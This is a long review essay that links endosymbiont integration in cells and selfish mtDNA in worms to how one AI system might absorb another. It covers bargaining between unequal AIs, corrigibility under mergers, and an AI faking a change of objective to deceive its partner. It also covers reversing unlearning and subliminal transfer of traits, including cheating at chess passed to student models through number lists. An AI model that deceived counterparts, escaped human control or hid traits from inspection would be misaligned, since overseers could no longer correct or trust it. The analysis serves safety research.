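Because the two reproduce together, the host's reproduction depends on the bacterium's, even though the host controls how the bacterium divides. Many of the distorted cells had grown extra flagella and their mtDNA had separated into several masses, but they still had only one enlarged nucleus. Failure to divide the bacterium apparently prevented the host from completing its own division. In the strain the researchers used, cells that lose the bacterium also die.

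Hammond, Chmelová and colleagues (2026), in *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, looked for more host proteins of this kind. They broke the cells open gently and spun the contents at increasing speeds. Parts of a cell settle at different speeds, so proteins that settle together probably come from the same part. The method assigned 430 proteins to the bacterium. Nuclear genes encode 11 of them (2.6%), including four that were already known, such as ETP2. The researchers confirmed that a fifth, ETP10, is in the bacterium by making it glow. The other six still need testing.

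The true number is probably higher than 11. The method missed ETP9, most likely because that protein joins the bacterium only late in division, and it could not place two other known proteins because they were too scarce. The total is still far below the hundreds of proteins that chromatophores import. A host can evidently control when an endosymbiont divides while supplying it with very few proteins.

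None of the host proteins found so far at the bacterium came from a bacterial gene. The one gene known to have moved from the bacterium to the nucleus encodes an enzyme that goes to a different part of the cell. Hammond and colleagues do not rule out finding other transferred genes, but on present evidence the host gained control over the bacterium's division without endosymbiotic gene transfer.

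### Division in step in UCYN-A

UCYN-A, the nitrogen-fixing organelle that imports hundreds of proteins from its algal host, also divides in step with it. UCYN-A splits in the early evening, and the alga divides later that night. *The Transcriptional Cycle Is Suited to Daytime N2 Fixation* (Muñoz-Marin, 2019) reports that about 60% of the cells counted between 21:00 and 03:00 were single hosts with two UCYN-A.

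*Critical Role of Light in the Growth and Activity* describes experiments on what triggers this division. In continuous darkness, UCYN-A did not divide. When light returned, it divided at the usual time of day, though in fewer cells. A chemical that blocks the alga's photosynthesis also disrupted division under a normal light-dark cycle, even when the researchers added it after a full morning of light. UCYN-A therefore needs something that depends on the host's photosynthesis, not just light.

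This is weaker evidence of control than the *Angomonas* experiments provide. UCYN-A lives on carbon compounds from the alga, so it may simply have lacked the food to divide. The researchers claim only that its replication and division are at least partly under host control. To show more, they would need to find a host protein that acts on division, as ETP9 does.

### Selfish mtDNA in worms

Mitochondria have been under host control for much longer than either of these endosymbionts, yet some mtDNA variants still multiply at their host's expense. The best-studied is *uaDf5*, a deletion in the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* that removes 11 genes. In worms that carry it, about 60% of the mtDNA has the deletion. Researchers followed lines of these worms for over 100 generations, and no line lost the deletion or came to have only mtDNA with the deletion.

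Gitschlag and colleagues measured selection on the deletion *uaDf5* separately within and between worms. To measure it within worms, they compared the deletion's share in individual parents and their offspring, which shows how that share changes before carriers compete with other worms. The share fell between parent and embryo, then rose as the offspring grew, and on average ended higher than in the parent. The gain was smaller when the parent's share was already large, and it disappeared when that share was around 75–80%.

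Worms carrying the deletion respired less, developed more slowly and had fewer offspring than normal worms. When the two kinds shared plates for ten generations, the proportion of carriers fell in all eight populations. In populations made up only of carriers, the deletion's share stayed near 60%. Selection within worms pushes this share up, while selection between worms favours carriers with less of the deletion, and the two seem to balance near 60%.

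The host regulates its mtDNA copy number, but this fails to contain the deletion *uaDf5*. Suppose a cell normally has 100 copies of mtDNA. If 60% of its mtDNA carried *uaDf5*, it might have 100 normal copies and 150 with the deletion, because the mutant copies mostly add to the normal ones rather than replace them. The host keeps the number of normal copies fairly steady, but the number of mutant copies varies much more.

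Cells often respond to poor respiration by making more mtDNA. This may help for a while, but it also makes more copies of the faulty variant that caused the problem. Sequeira, O'Keefe and colleagues (2024), in *Friend turned foe*, refer to a "tragedy of the cytoplasmic commons". All the mtDNA in a cell shares the damage that a faulty variant does, so the variant is at no disadvantage relative to the rest of the cell's mtDNA.

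Making more mtDNA does not fully explain the spread of *uaDf5*. If both types increased by a fifth, to 120 normal copies and 180 deleted ones, *uaDf5* would still make up 60%. To spread, it must make up more than 60% of the new copies. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024) notes that experiments in this worm have not supported the explanation that *uaDf5* copies faster because it is shorter. Gitschlag and colleagues raise another possibility, that the host directs new production towards the mitochondria that work worst.

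Dubie and colleagues traced another deletion from its origin. It removes 499 letters of *ctb-1*, the gene for cytochrome b, and arose between generations 25 and 51 of a line of worms. The researchers bred each generation from a single worm, so the worms could not compete to reproduce and selection between them was very weak. The deletion made up 38% of the mtDNA by generation 71 and 90% by generation 96.

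The mtDNA with this deletion later acquired three mutations in another respiratory gene. These mutations reduced the worms' fitness further, yet by the end of the experiment every molecule with the deletion carried all three. Dubie and colleagues then restarted evolution from worms frozen at different generations. The results suggested that two of the mutations helped the deletion spread, though the researchers do not know how.

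In a single line of worms, a deletion's share of the mtDNA can rise by chance. For a third deletion, *meuDf1*, Sequeira and colleagues started 15 lines from the offspring of one worm in which 34% of the mtDNA carried the deletion, and they continued each line from a single worm per generation. Chance alone would raise the share in some lines and lower it in others, with little change in the average. They found instead that the deletion had a strong transmission advantage. Worms carrying it had 35% more mtDNA than normal worms.

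Carriers of *meuDf1* had a relative fitness of about 0.6 in competition with normal worms, so the ratio of carriers to normal worms is multiplied by 0.6 each generation. If the two start in equal numbers, the ratio after five generations is 0.6⁵, or 0.08, and carriers make up only 7% of the population. Selection between worms can thus remove a deletion quickly, but only if the carriers have healthier worms to compete with.

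### How food changes the balance

Gitschlag and colleagues fed worms either a normal amount of dead bacteria or a hundredth of that amount to see whether food affects both levels of selection. Well-fed worms had a larger share of *uaDf5*. Their share fell between parent and embryo and rose again during growth, but neither change occurred in poorly fed worms.

Food affects mtDNA partly through insulin signals, which promote the growth of the egg-producing tissue that holds most of an adult worm's mtDNA. Worms with a faulty insulin receptor react as if they were starving, even when they have food. Compared with other carriers of *uaDf5*, they had less *uaDf5* but almost as much normal mtDNA. The difference disappeared when the researchers also removed DAF-16, a gene-regulating protein that restrains the growth of egg-producing tissue when insulin signals are weak. Blocking mitophagy, cell death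 or mitochondrial division did not restore the missing mtDNA. Weak insulin signals therefore seem to limit how much mtDNA the worm makes rather than increase its destruction.

In worms without DAF-16, plentiful food increased the total amount of mtDNA but not the share with the *uaDf5* deletion. That share rose only when worms had both plentiful food and DAF-16, perhaps because DAF-16 also activates genes that help cells cope with stress.

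DAF-16 also protected the deletion from selection between worms. Food shortage had no significant effect on this selection in worms with DAF-16, but strengthened it in worms without it. DAF-16 helps carriers survive hunger, which helps the deletion persist. These results may not apply directly to wild worms, since *uaDf5* spread less on dead bacteria than on live ones, even when food was plentiful.

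### What gene loss cannot do

Gene loss can stop an endosymbiont from living alone, but it does not ensure that the endosymbiont multiplies at the right time or in the right numbers. If the bacterium inside *Angomonas deanei* had lost its division genes and the host had supplied nothing in their place, the bacterium could not have reproduced. Künzel, van Geelen-Kuenzel and colleagues (2026) attribute the bacterium's synchrony with its host to the loss of most of its own division machinery, combined with the evolution of host proteins that act on the bacterium.

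Losing more genes does not make mtDNA less harmful to its host. The variant *uaDf5* is even more dependent than ordinary mtDNA, because it needs intact mtDNA in the same worm as well as proteins from the nucleus, yet it still spreads within worms. Control of replication can limit a variant's advantage inside its host, which gene loss cannot do. But the worm's control mostly affects the total amount of mtDNA and only partly distinguishes one variant from another, so selection between worms is also needed to limit the spread of harmful variants. That selection was too weak to stop the *ctb-1* deletion from reaching 90% in the line where each generation came from a single worm.

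## What it would mean for one AI system to absorb another

A stronger AI system could absorb a weaker one by making it a component, without giving any weight to the weaker system's goals. Much of the writing about AI mergers assumes instead that the two systems would agree to merge, which usually means adopting a compromise objective and pursuing it together. Two AI systems might be able to reach such an agreement, unlike the host cell and the bacterium.

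### Merging by agreement

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. ("Prefers" means only that the system reliably acts to bring the outcome about.) Two systems, A and B, could form a compromise objective by adding their utility functions together:

U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much A's preferences count. A and B could each rewrite themselves to pursue U, or jointly build a successor that pursues U and give it their resources.

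In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, said that AI systems would probably be able to coordinate more easily than people can, for example by merging their utility functions. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines used the same law to keep peace with people as among themselves. Dai replied that machines able to merge would not need law to keep peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve that law.

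His other point is about systems that people can shut down or change, which AI safety researchers call corrigible. Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If their successor is corrigible, B has handed its resources to a system that people can shut down. If it isn't, people have lost control of A. Dai concluded that such a merger seems impossible, which would put corrigible systems at a disadvantage if merging is valuable. He offered this as an argument for discussion, not a proof. The argument applies less to absorption, because a corrigible system could take in a weaker one as a component and remain under human control.

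*Value handshakes* illustrates the compromise with a story by the blogger Scott Alexander. One superintelligent AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they can instead rewrite themselves as one system that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This could be better for both than dividing the universe, because the merged system can use each resource for the product it suits better, and no outsider can set the two against each other. The story assumes that they trust each other and agree on the odds.

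### When the two systems disagree about the world

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, when both parties have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights are not enough when the parties' beliefs differ.

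In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

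No fixed weights can produce this policy. If one person's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives that person the whole cake whatever its colour. Otherwise, it can do no better than halve the cake. The robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot sees. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice's weight is now nine times Bob's, so she gets the whole cake.

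Critch was writing about people, companies or states that build a machine together, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) extends the lesson to contracts, treaties and joint ventures. The same mathematics would apply to two AI systems. If the stronger system, A, also predicts better, the weaker system, B, loses influence. Suppose B starts with a weight of 0.18, and A repeatedly gives a probability of 0.6 to what happens while B gives 0.5. The ratio of A's weight to B's grows by a fifth with each observation, so after ten observations B's weight is about 0.03.

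B would accept these terms in advance because it expects to predict better than A. But if B recognised that A was the better predictor, it could adopt A's beliefs, and the weights would stay fixed. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic when one party has seen things the other has not.

His theorem also does not set the starting weights. A policy that serves A and ignores B is Pareto-optimal too, since any change in B's favour would make A worse off. Critch leaves open how to ensure that each party gets at least as much as it could get by refusing the deal.

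### An unequal bargain

Suppose A has a 0.9 probability of winning a conflict with B, and the conflict would destroy 20% of their combined resources. The winner takes the remaining 0.8. A's outside option is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and B's is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. These sum to 0.80, so an agreement saves 0.20 for them to divide.

John Nash's solution to such problems maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. Here it gives each party half of the 0.20, so A gets 0.82 and B gets 0.18. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a version in which one party can have more bargaining power, for instance because it is more patient or acts faster. If A's bargaining power is p, its share is 0.72 + 0.20p. With p = 0.9, A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.10, the same as dividing everything in proportion to each party's chance of victory, as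 in Alexander's story. As p approaches 1, B's share falls towards 0.08.

In Mohseni's model of people and AI, bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two met. The same is true of any unequal pair. If B controlled 0.25 of the resources before A appeared, a share of 0.18 is better than fighting but leaves B worse off than it was before, like the victim in Law and Dieckmann's model.

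A share of 0.18 is also different from a weight of 0.18. If each system cares only about how much it gets, the weighted sum is highest when the system with the larger weight gets everything. A and B could draw lots instead, with an 18% chance that the successor pursues only B's objective. Or they could give the successor an objective that is highest at the agreed division, such as

U = 0.82 ln(a) + 0.18 ln(b)

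where a and b are the shares of resources that serve A's goals and B's goals.

### After B can no longer act alone

Now suppose B hands over its computing power, its passwords and every copy of its program in return for A's promise of 0.18. B then has no chance of winning a conflict and no way to cause damage, so its outside option is 0 and A's is 1. If A can reopen the bargain, there is nothing left to divide and B gets nothing.

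B can foresee this, so it would rather fight for 0.08 than hand everything over for a worthless promise. A then expects 0.72 instead of 0.82, so A is also worse off because it can't bind itself. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that commitment problems like this can prevent cooperation even when neither party has hidden information. The usual remedy is to restrict what the parties can do or penalise them for breaking their word.

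A real change in A's objective would solve the problem differently. Suppose A adopts the logarithmic objective above and later considers cutting B's share from 0.18 to 0.08. The cut would raise A's own share from 0.82 to 0.92, which is a gain under its old objective, but it would lower U, its new objective, from −0.47 to −0.52. This calculation does not include B's outside option, so B's helplessness no longer matters.

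The form of the new objective matters, however. Suppose A's objective is an ordinary weighted sum, A gets κ units of what it wants from each unit of resources, and B's share x is worth v to B. If A puts a weight of α on B's payoff, leaving B its share is worthwhile only if αv is at least (1 − α)κx. This means

α ≥ κx / (κx + v)

Mohseni derives the same bound for an AI that no longer needs people. With x = 0.18 and v = 1, the minimum weight is 0.15 when κ is 1, 0.64 when κ is 10 and 0.95 when κ is 100. A weight that protects B at first could therefore stop protecting it as A becomes more capable, provided A can always use more resources. With the logarithmic objective, greater productivity leaves the best division unchanged, because ln(κa) = ln(κ) + ln(a) and so it only adds a constant to U.

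B might instead give up its independence in small steps. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where today's division sets each state's chance of winning a war tomorrow. In the basic version, one state makes all the demands, and each time it demands as much as it can without making the other better off fighting. If a little more territory greatly improves the odds of winning, an initially weaker state loses nearly everything without a war. If territory has less effect on the odds, the two settle on a stable division.

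In this model, the state that gives way gets as much over the whole period as it could have expected from fighting at the start, but no more. Fearon found that war becomes possible when a single concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when one state gains land beyond a mountain range. An AI system could give up its computing power gradually, but handing over its last independent copy might cause such a jump.

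### Could real AI systems make such a deal?

Today's AI systems are neural networks, and they have no written utility function that anyone could add to another system's. Their goals may not be stable either. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that changing a task's framing or a model's assigned role can greatly change how cooperatively current models behave. In a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, some agents appeared to give up their own chances of success to help the group. It is unclear whether they valued helping the others for its own sake.

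Two systems might not need explicit utility functions to build a successor that reflects the values of both. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI agents based on language models could commit to values, including both the outcomes they care about and the norms they follow. It leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles. More advanced systems may also develop more stable goals, since these would make them harder to manipulate. Agreed mergers therefore remain possible, but results like Critch's would be hard to apply without clear weights.

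One AI system can absorb another without sharing its goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how a corporation run by AI systems could take in others whose goals differ from its own. The corporation would limit their permissions and, in exchange for their work, let them use a small share of its resources for their own purposes. As in ordinary employment, the absorbed systems' goals would remain distinct from the corporation's.

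A harder problem is checking that A has changed its objective. A could show B one program and run another. Even if B sees the right program, it may not be able to tell what the program's objective is. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that AI utility functions are opaque even to developers. The inequality between A and B makes this worse, because B has to check a system more capable than itself, and B is the one giving up its means of retreat.

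B does not need complete certainty. Suppose it believes the change is genuine with probability q and expects nothing if it is fake. Handing over is worthwhile if q times the promised share is at least 0.08:

| A's promise to B | Smallest q at which B should accept |
|---|---|
| 0.28 (all of the saving) | 29% |
| 0.18 (half of the saving) | 44% |
| 0.10 (a tenth of the saving) | 80% |
| 0.08 (none of the saving) | 100% |

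An honest A could therefore make up for some of B's doubt by offering more. But a dishonest A could promise just as much, since it does not intend to keep its promise, so a generous offer is no evidence of honesty. If B cannot tell the two apart and dishonest systems are common, it should refuse, even though an honest A would lose as well. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the related point that if both sides see after a conflict that an agreement would have been better, it doesn't follow that either chose badly given what it knew beforehand.

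The two systems could build the successor together, so that each can inspect every part, or rely on an outside enforcer. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that an enforcer must first know what the parties agreed, and it tests contracts between language-model agents written in anything from formal code to ordinary language. The enforcer would also have to stay strong enough to restrain A after A has taken over B's resources. Similarity between the systems may also help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI agents may often meet others based on the same model, and each could then expect the other to choose as it does. Similarity helps less when one system is far more capable than the other.

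Some writers doubt that the stronger party would bargain at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that negotiation depends on a balance of power, and compares a superintelligent AI among people to an invasive species. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares rejects the suggestion that a powerful AI would have game-theoretic reasons to leave humanity a few stars.

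The worked bargain supports them when the imbalance is large. If A has a 0.99 probability of winning and the conflict would destroy only 2% of the resources, B can expect just under 0.01 of the resources from fighting. Adding half of the resources saved by avoiding conflict brings its share to about 0.02. B's share falls to zero as A's victory becomes certain and the loss from conflict disappears. B can expect more only if it can still do damage, if A needs something from it, or if A already cares about B's goals.

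### Sharing an objective or sharing a fate

Mitochondria die when their host cell dies and pass to the daughter cells when it divides. They share the host's fate, though they never received a share in its objective. Strictly speaking, neither partner had an objective, but natural selection favoured hosts that reproduced well, whether or not the bacterium kept its independent way of life.

Mohseni considers mitochondria as a possible counterexample to his claim that very unequal partnerships do not stay good for both sides. He replies that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker, or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction and keeps it on its own terms. *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria once it could do without them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

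If A would produce 15% less without B, it has a reason to spend up to 0.15 on keeping B running, even if B could never win a conflict. But if A has all the bargaining power, it will spend only what B needs to do its work, which might be 0.02. If several other systems could do the same work, A does not need this particular B, just as the weevils could replace *Nardonella*. Mohseni shows that interchangeable suppliers each get no more than they would have without a deal.

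One advantage of a shared fate is that B does not have to trust A. As long as A needs B, harming B also harms A, and B can know this without inspecting A's program. A share in A's objective is harder to verify, but it can protect B's goals after B stops being useful.

Preserving an absorbed system's goals does not guarantee that the system keeps running, or vice versa. A successor with a compromise objective could delete the program whose goal was to make thumbtacks and still make thumbtacks. An absorbed system could also run for as long as the stronger one does, as mitochondria last as long as their host's lineage needs them, while its original goals have no influence on the stronger system's decisions.

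## Counterparts of gene loss and gene transfer in AI systems

A mitochondrion stays in its cell partly because it has lost the genes it would need to live outside. A stronger AI system, A, could similarly try to keep a weaker one, B, dependent on it by removing abilities that B needs to work alone. A could also copy B's abilities into itself, as the nucleus acquired copies of mitochondrial genes. Researchers have tested ways of doing both, but usually to make models safer or cheaper, so applying their results to mergers is an inference.

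A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model uses its weights to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve these predictions. Developers usually train a base model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

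### Removing an ability

An endosymbiont's unused genes decay on their own, but a neural network keeps its unused abilities because its weights stay the same until someone changes them. To make B dependent on A, A or its developers would have to remove the ability through further training, which researchers call unlearning.

Most unlearning is easy to reverse. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights to forget facts about cyberattacks. They then retrained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. With a widely used unlearning method called RMU, the model's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to guessing among four answers. After the retraining, it rose to 54.6%. The retraining had not covered the facts in the test, so the model must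 still have contained most of them.

Another study, described in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), likewise found that existing unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), rephrasing a question or translating it into another language can bring out the supposedly forgotten answer without retraining.

Xiao and colleagues explain the fragility by looking at how a model represents text internally, as long lists of numbers. These lists vary much more in some directions than in others, and unlearning mostly changes the directions with the most variation. Retraining reverses a change in a given direction by roughly

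1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore aimed their unlearning at the directions with little variation. With their best combination of methods, accuracy on the cyberattack questions was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after retraining, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge.

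A more thorough approach is to build a new network. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they retrained both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the English-only model learned slowly. This shows that two systems can behave alike while one keeps a hidden ability.

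Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. They then replaced the English-only model with a bilingual model that had undergone ordinary unlearning, which a developer could obtain more easily. New networks trained on its outputs learned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model relearned it. The same approach worked when they removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

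Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

The model is unchanged when α is 0 and becomes a fresh random network when α and β are both 1. The damaged model then learns from the outputs of the undamaged one. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning the unwanted material as well as a model that had never seen it, while using 60–80% of the computation needed to train such a model. The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model that Google had already trained. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, which Lee and colleagues attribute to repairing it with too little data.

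A student network also inherits the faults of the model it learns from. *DUET* (2026) reports that a student trained on the outputs of a model that had undergone too much unlearning lost much of its general knowledge and still did not properly forget the target material.

Removal is easier if developers prepare for it from the start. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on Wikipedia so that articles about biology changed only a reserved set of weights. After training, they set those weights to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its original level, compared with 13 million after RMU. This method would suit a component that developers planned to absorb before they trained it, but B would usually be fully trained before its merger with A began.

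These experiments suggest that A could remove an ability from B about as thoroughly as if B had never learned it. B could still relearn it with enough text and computing power, whereas a mitochondrion cannot regain a thousand lost genes. Making B permanently dependent would therefore also require preventing further training. The most reliable method, which Lee and colleagues tested, also replaces the old network with a new one, but the mitochondrion's line of descent continued as its genes disappeared.

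### A stored copy

Suppose B could do 100 units of useful work alone before the merger, but only 20 after A removed some of B's abilities. By Law and Dieckmann's measure, B's dependence is 80. But a copy of B saved before the merger can still do 100 units alone, so only the altered version has become dependent.

Some developers already keep such copies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make old models available again. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers.

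An archive restores B's outside option only if someone is willing to run the copy. Anthropic, for example, holds the weights of its retired models, which cannot restart themselves. If A held the only archive, A could delete it and leave B no better off than without one. A copy held by an independent party would protect B better. It would prevent B's outside option from falling to zero, as it did in the bargain described earlier once B had handed over every copy of its program. But the restored copy would not get back the computing power that B had given up. It might also face stronger rivals than before, as the algae that escaped from *Tetrahymena* did.

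### Copying abilities through outputs

In gene transfer, a copy of an organelle's gene starts working in the nucleus and the original disappears. The closest AI counterpart for two unrelated systems is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes two forms.

With hard labels, the teacher produces text and the student learns to predict it. To learn B's skill in chemistry, A could give B thousands of chemistry problems, record the answers and train on them.

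With soft labels, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher happened to choose. Suppose that at some point in a text B gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while A gives them 0.6 and 0.4. A common measure of the gap is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23

The gap is zero when the probabilities match. Training adjusts A's weights to reduce it, averaged over a great many such points.

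Soft labels work only where the two models divide text into the same tokens. When Tang and colleagues used models from different families, they had to restrict the comparison to shared tokens. This is a little like the obstacle to gene transfer in lineages where the mitochondrion and the nucleus use different genetic codes. Hard labels avoid the token mismatch because A can divide B's text into A's own tokens.

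Distillation trains a student network to reproduce another network's behaviour rather than its weights, so the student does not acquire abilities that the outputs do not reveal. This is why Lee and colleagues' new networks did not acquire Korean. A transferred gene starts as an exact copy of a DNA sequence, but a distilled ability is an approximation that the student builds in its own way.

A may be able to copy B without B's consent, because access to B's answers can be enough. Anthropic says it has reduced illicit distillation by more than 90%, which implies that other developers had been copying its models' abilities without permission.

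### Averaging weights

A more direct method is to combine the models' weights. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) describes the usual case, in which developers fine-tune several copies of one base model for different tasks and then combine them into a single set of weights, without retraining on all the original data. The simplest way is to average the weights.

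Real models have billions of weights, but three are enough to show what happens:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Copy fine-tuned for law | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| Copy fine-tuned for chemistry | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two copies | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The average keeps half of law training's change to the first weight and half of chemistry training's change to the second. For the third weight, the two changes cancel out. This agrees with *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), which found that merging works when the changes from fine-tuning point in similar directions and fails when they conflict.

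Two models that started from different random weights usually cannot be averaged, even if they do the same task equally well. For example, two versions of a tiny network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two internal units can both output 3x₁ + x₂. In the first version, unit 1 copies x₁, unit 2 copies x₂, and the output is 3 × unit 1 + unit 2. In the second, unit 1 copies x₂, unit 2 copies x₁, and the output is unit 1 + 3 × unit 2.

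Averaging the weights gives a network in which both units compute (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the output is twice their sum, 2x₁ + 2x₂. The two original networks compute the same function, and both give 3 for inputs of 1 and 0, but the averaged network gives 2.

A common base model largely avoids this problem, because the units already have their roles before fine-tuning begins. *Model Merging* (2026) cites this as part of the reason fine-tuned copies of one model can often simply be averaged. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared starting model perhaps the most critical condition for success. According to that paper, the copies stay within one region of possible weights where errors are low, so weights between theirs also tend to give low errors.

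Even then, success is not guaranteed. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that fine-tuned changes differ widely in how well their knowledge survives merging.

Weight merging therefore works best between closely related models, while the host and the bacterium were only distantly related. Genes could still move between them because a gene is a fairly self-contained stretch of DNA that most organisms read in nearly the same way. An ability in a neural network usually has no such boundaries. Shilov and colleagues had to control all of training to confine knowledge of biology to one set of weights. If A and B came from different base models, A would probably have to use distillation instead.

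### Traits that come along with unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer traits that nobody meant to copy, as Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) explains the design. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that might refer to owls and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl more often than a control student fine-tuned on an ordinary model's numbers.

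Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with openly available models, confirmed the effect, and also tested preferences for politicians. One model mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for him. A statistical test could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so inspecting the data might not have revealed the problem. However, the student named a few animals less often after training, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

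Abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model to count letters, which raised its accuracy to 95.2%. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the teacher's answers to general questions, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different base model stayed at about 9.5%, no better than its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

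Another experiment tested an ability that no model could have had beforehand, predicting the outputs of a small random network. The teacher's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in those outputs, the student's for 38% and a simple linear formula's for 27%. The transfer required soft labels, since with hard labels the student learned only the format of the answers.

The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that hidden abilities do not survive distillation. The results probably differ because their successful students began as copies of the teacher's base model, while Lee and colleagues' students began with random or damaged weights.

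Studies disagree on how much the starting model matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. With hard labels, this transfer was usually much weaker than when teacher and student came from the same model. In the same-model case, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points. With soft labels, students from the same model had no consistent advantage.

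In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) question how general subliminal learning is. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the rest fixed. They found that the effect depended on how many weights LoRA added, often disappeared when the instructions used in testing differed from those used in training, and did not occur when they adjusted all the weights. Tang and colleagues later found it in a small model even when they adjusted all the weights. The effect is therefore probably real but fragile, and its strength in a merger is hard to predict.

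The transfer of traits between models has a rough parallel in the mitochondrial DNA that leaks into the nucleus, but most of that DNA does nothing, whereas a transferred trait changes how the student model behaves. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher model cheat at a computer chess game and trained students only on lists of numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.

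### Running on what only the stronger system supplies

Protein import lets an organelle keep working after it has lost genes it needs. The AI counterpart would be a system B that has lost some knowledge or ability and works only when system A supplies what is missing.

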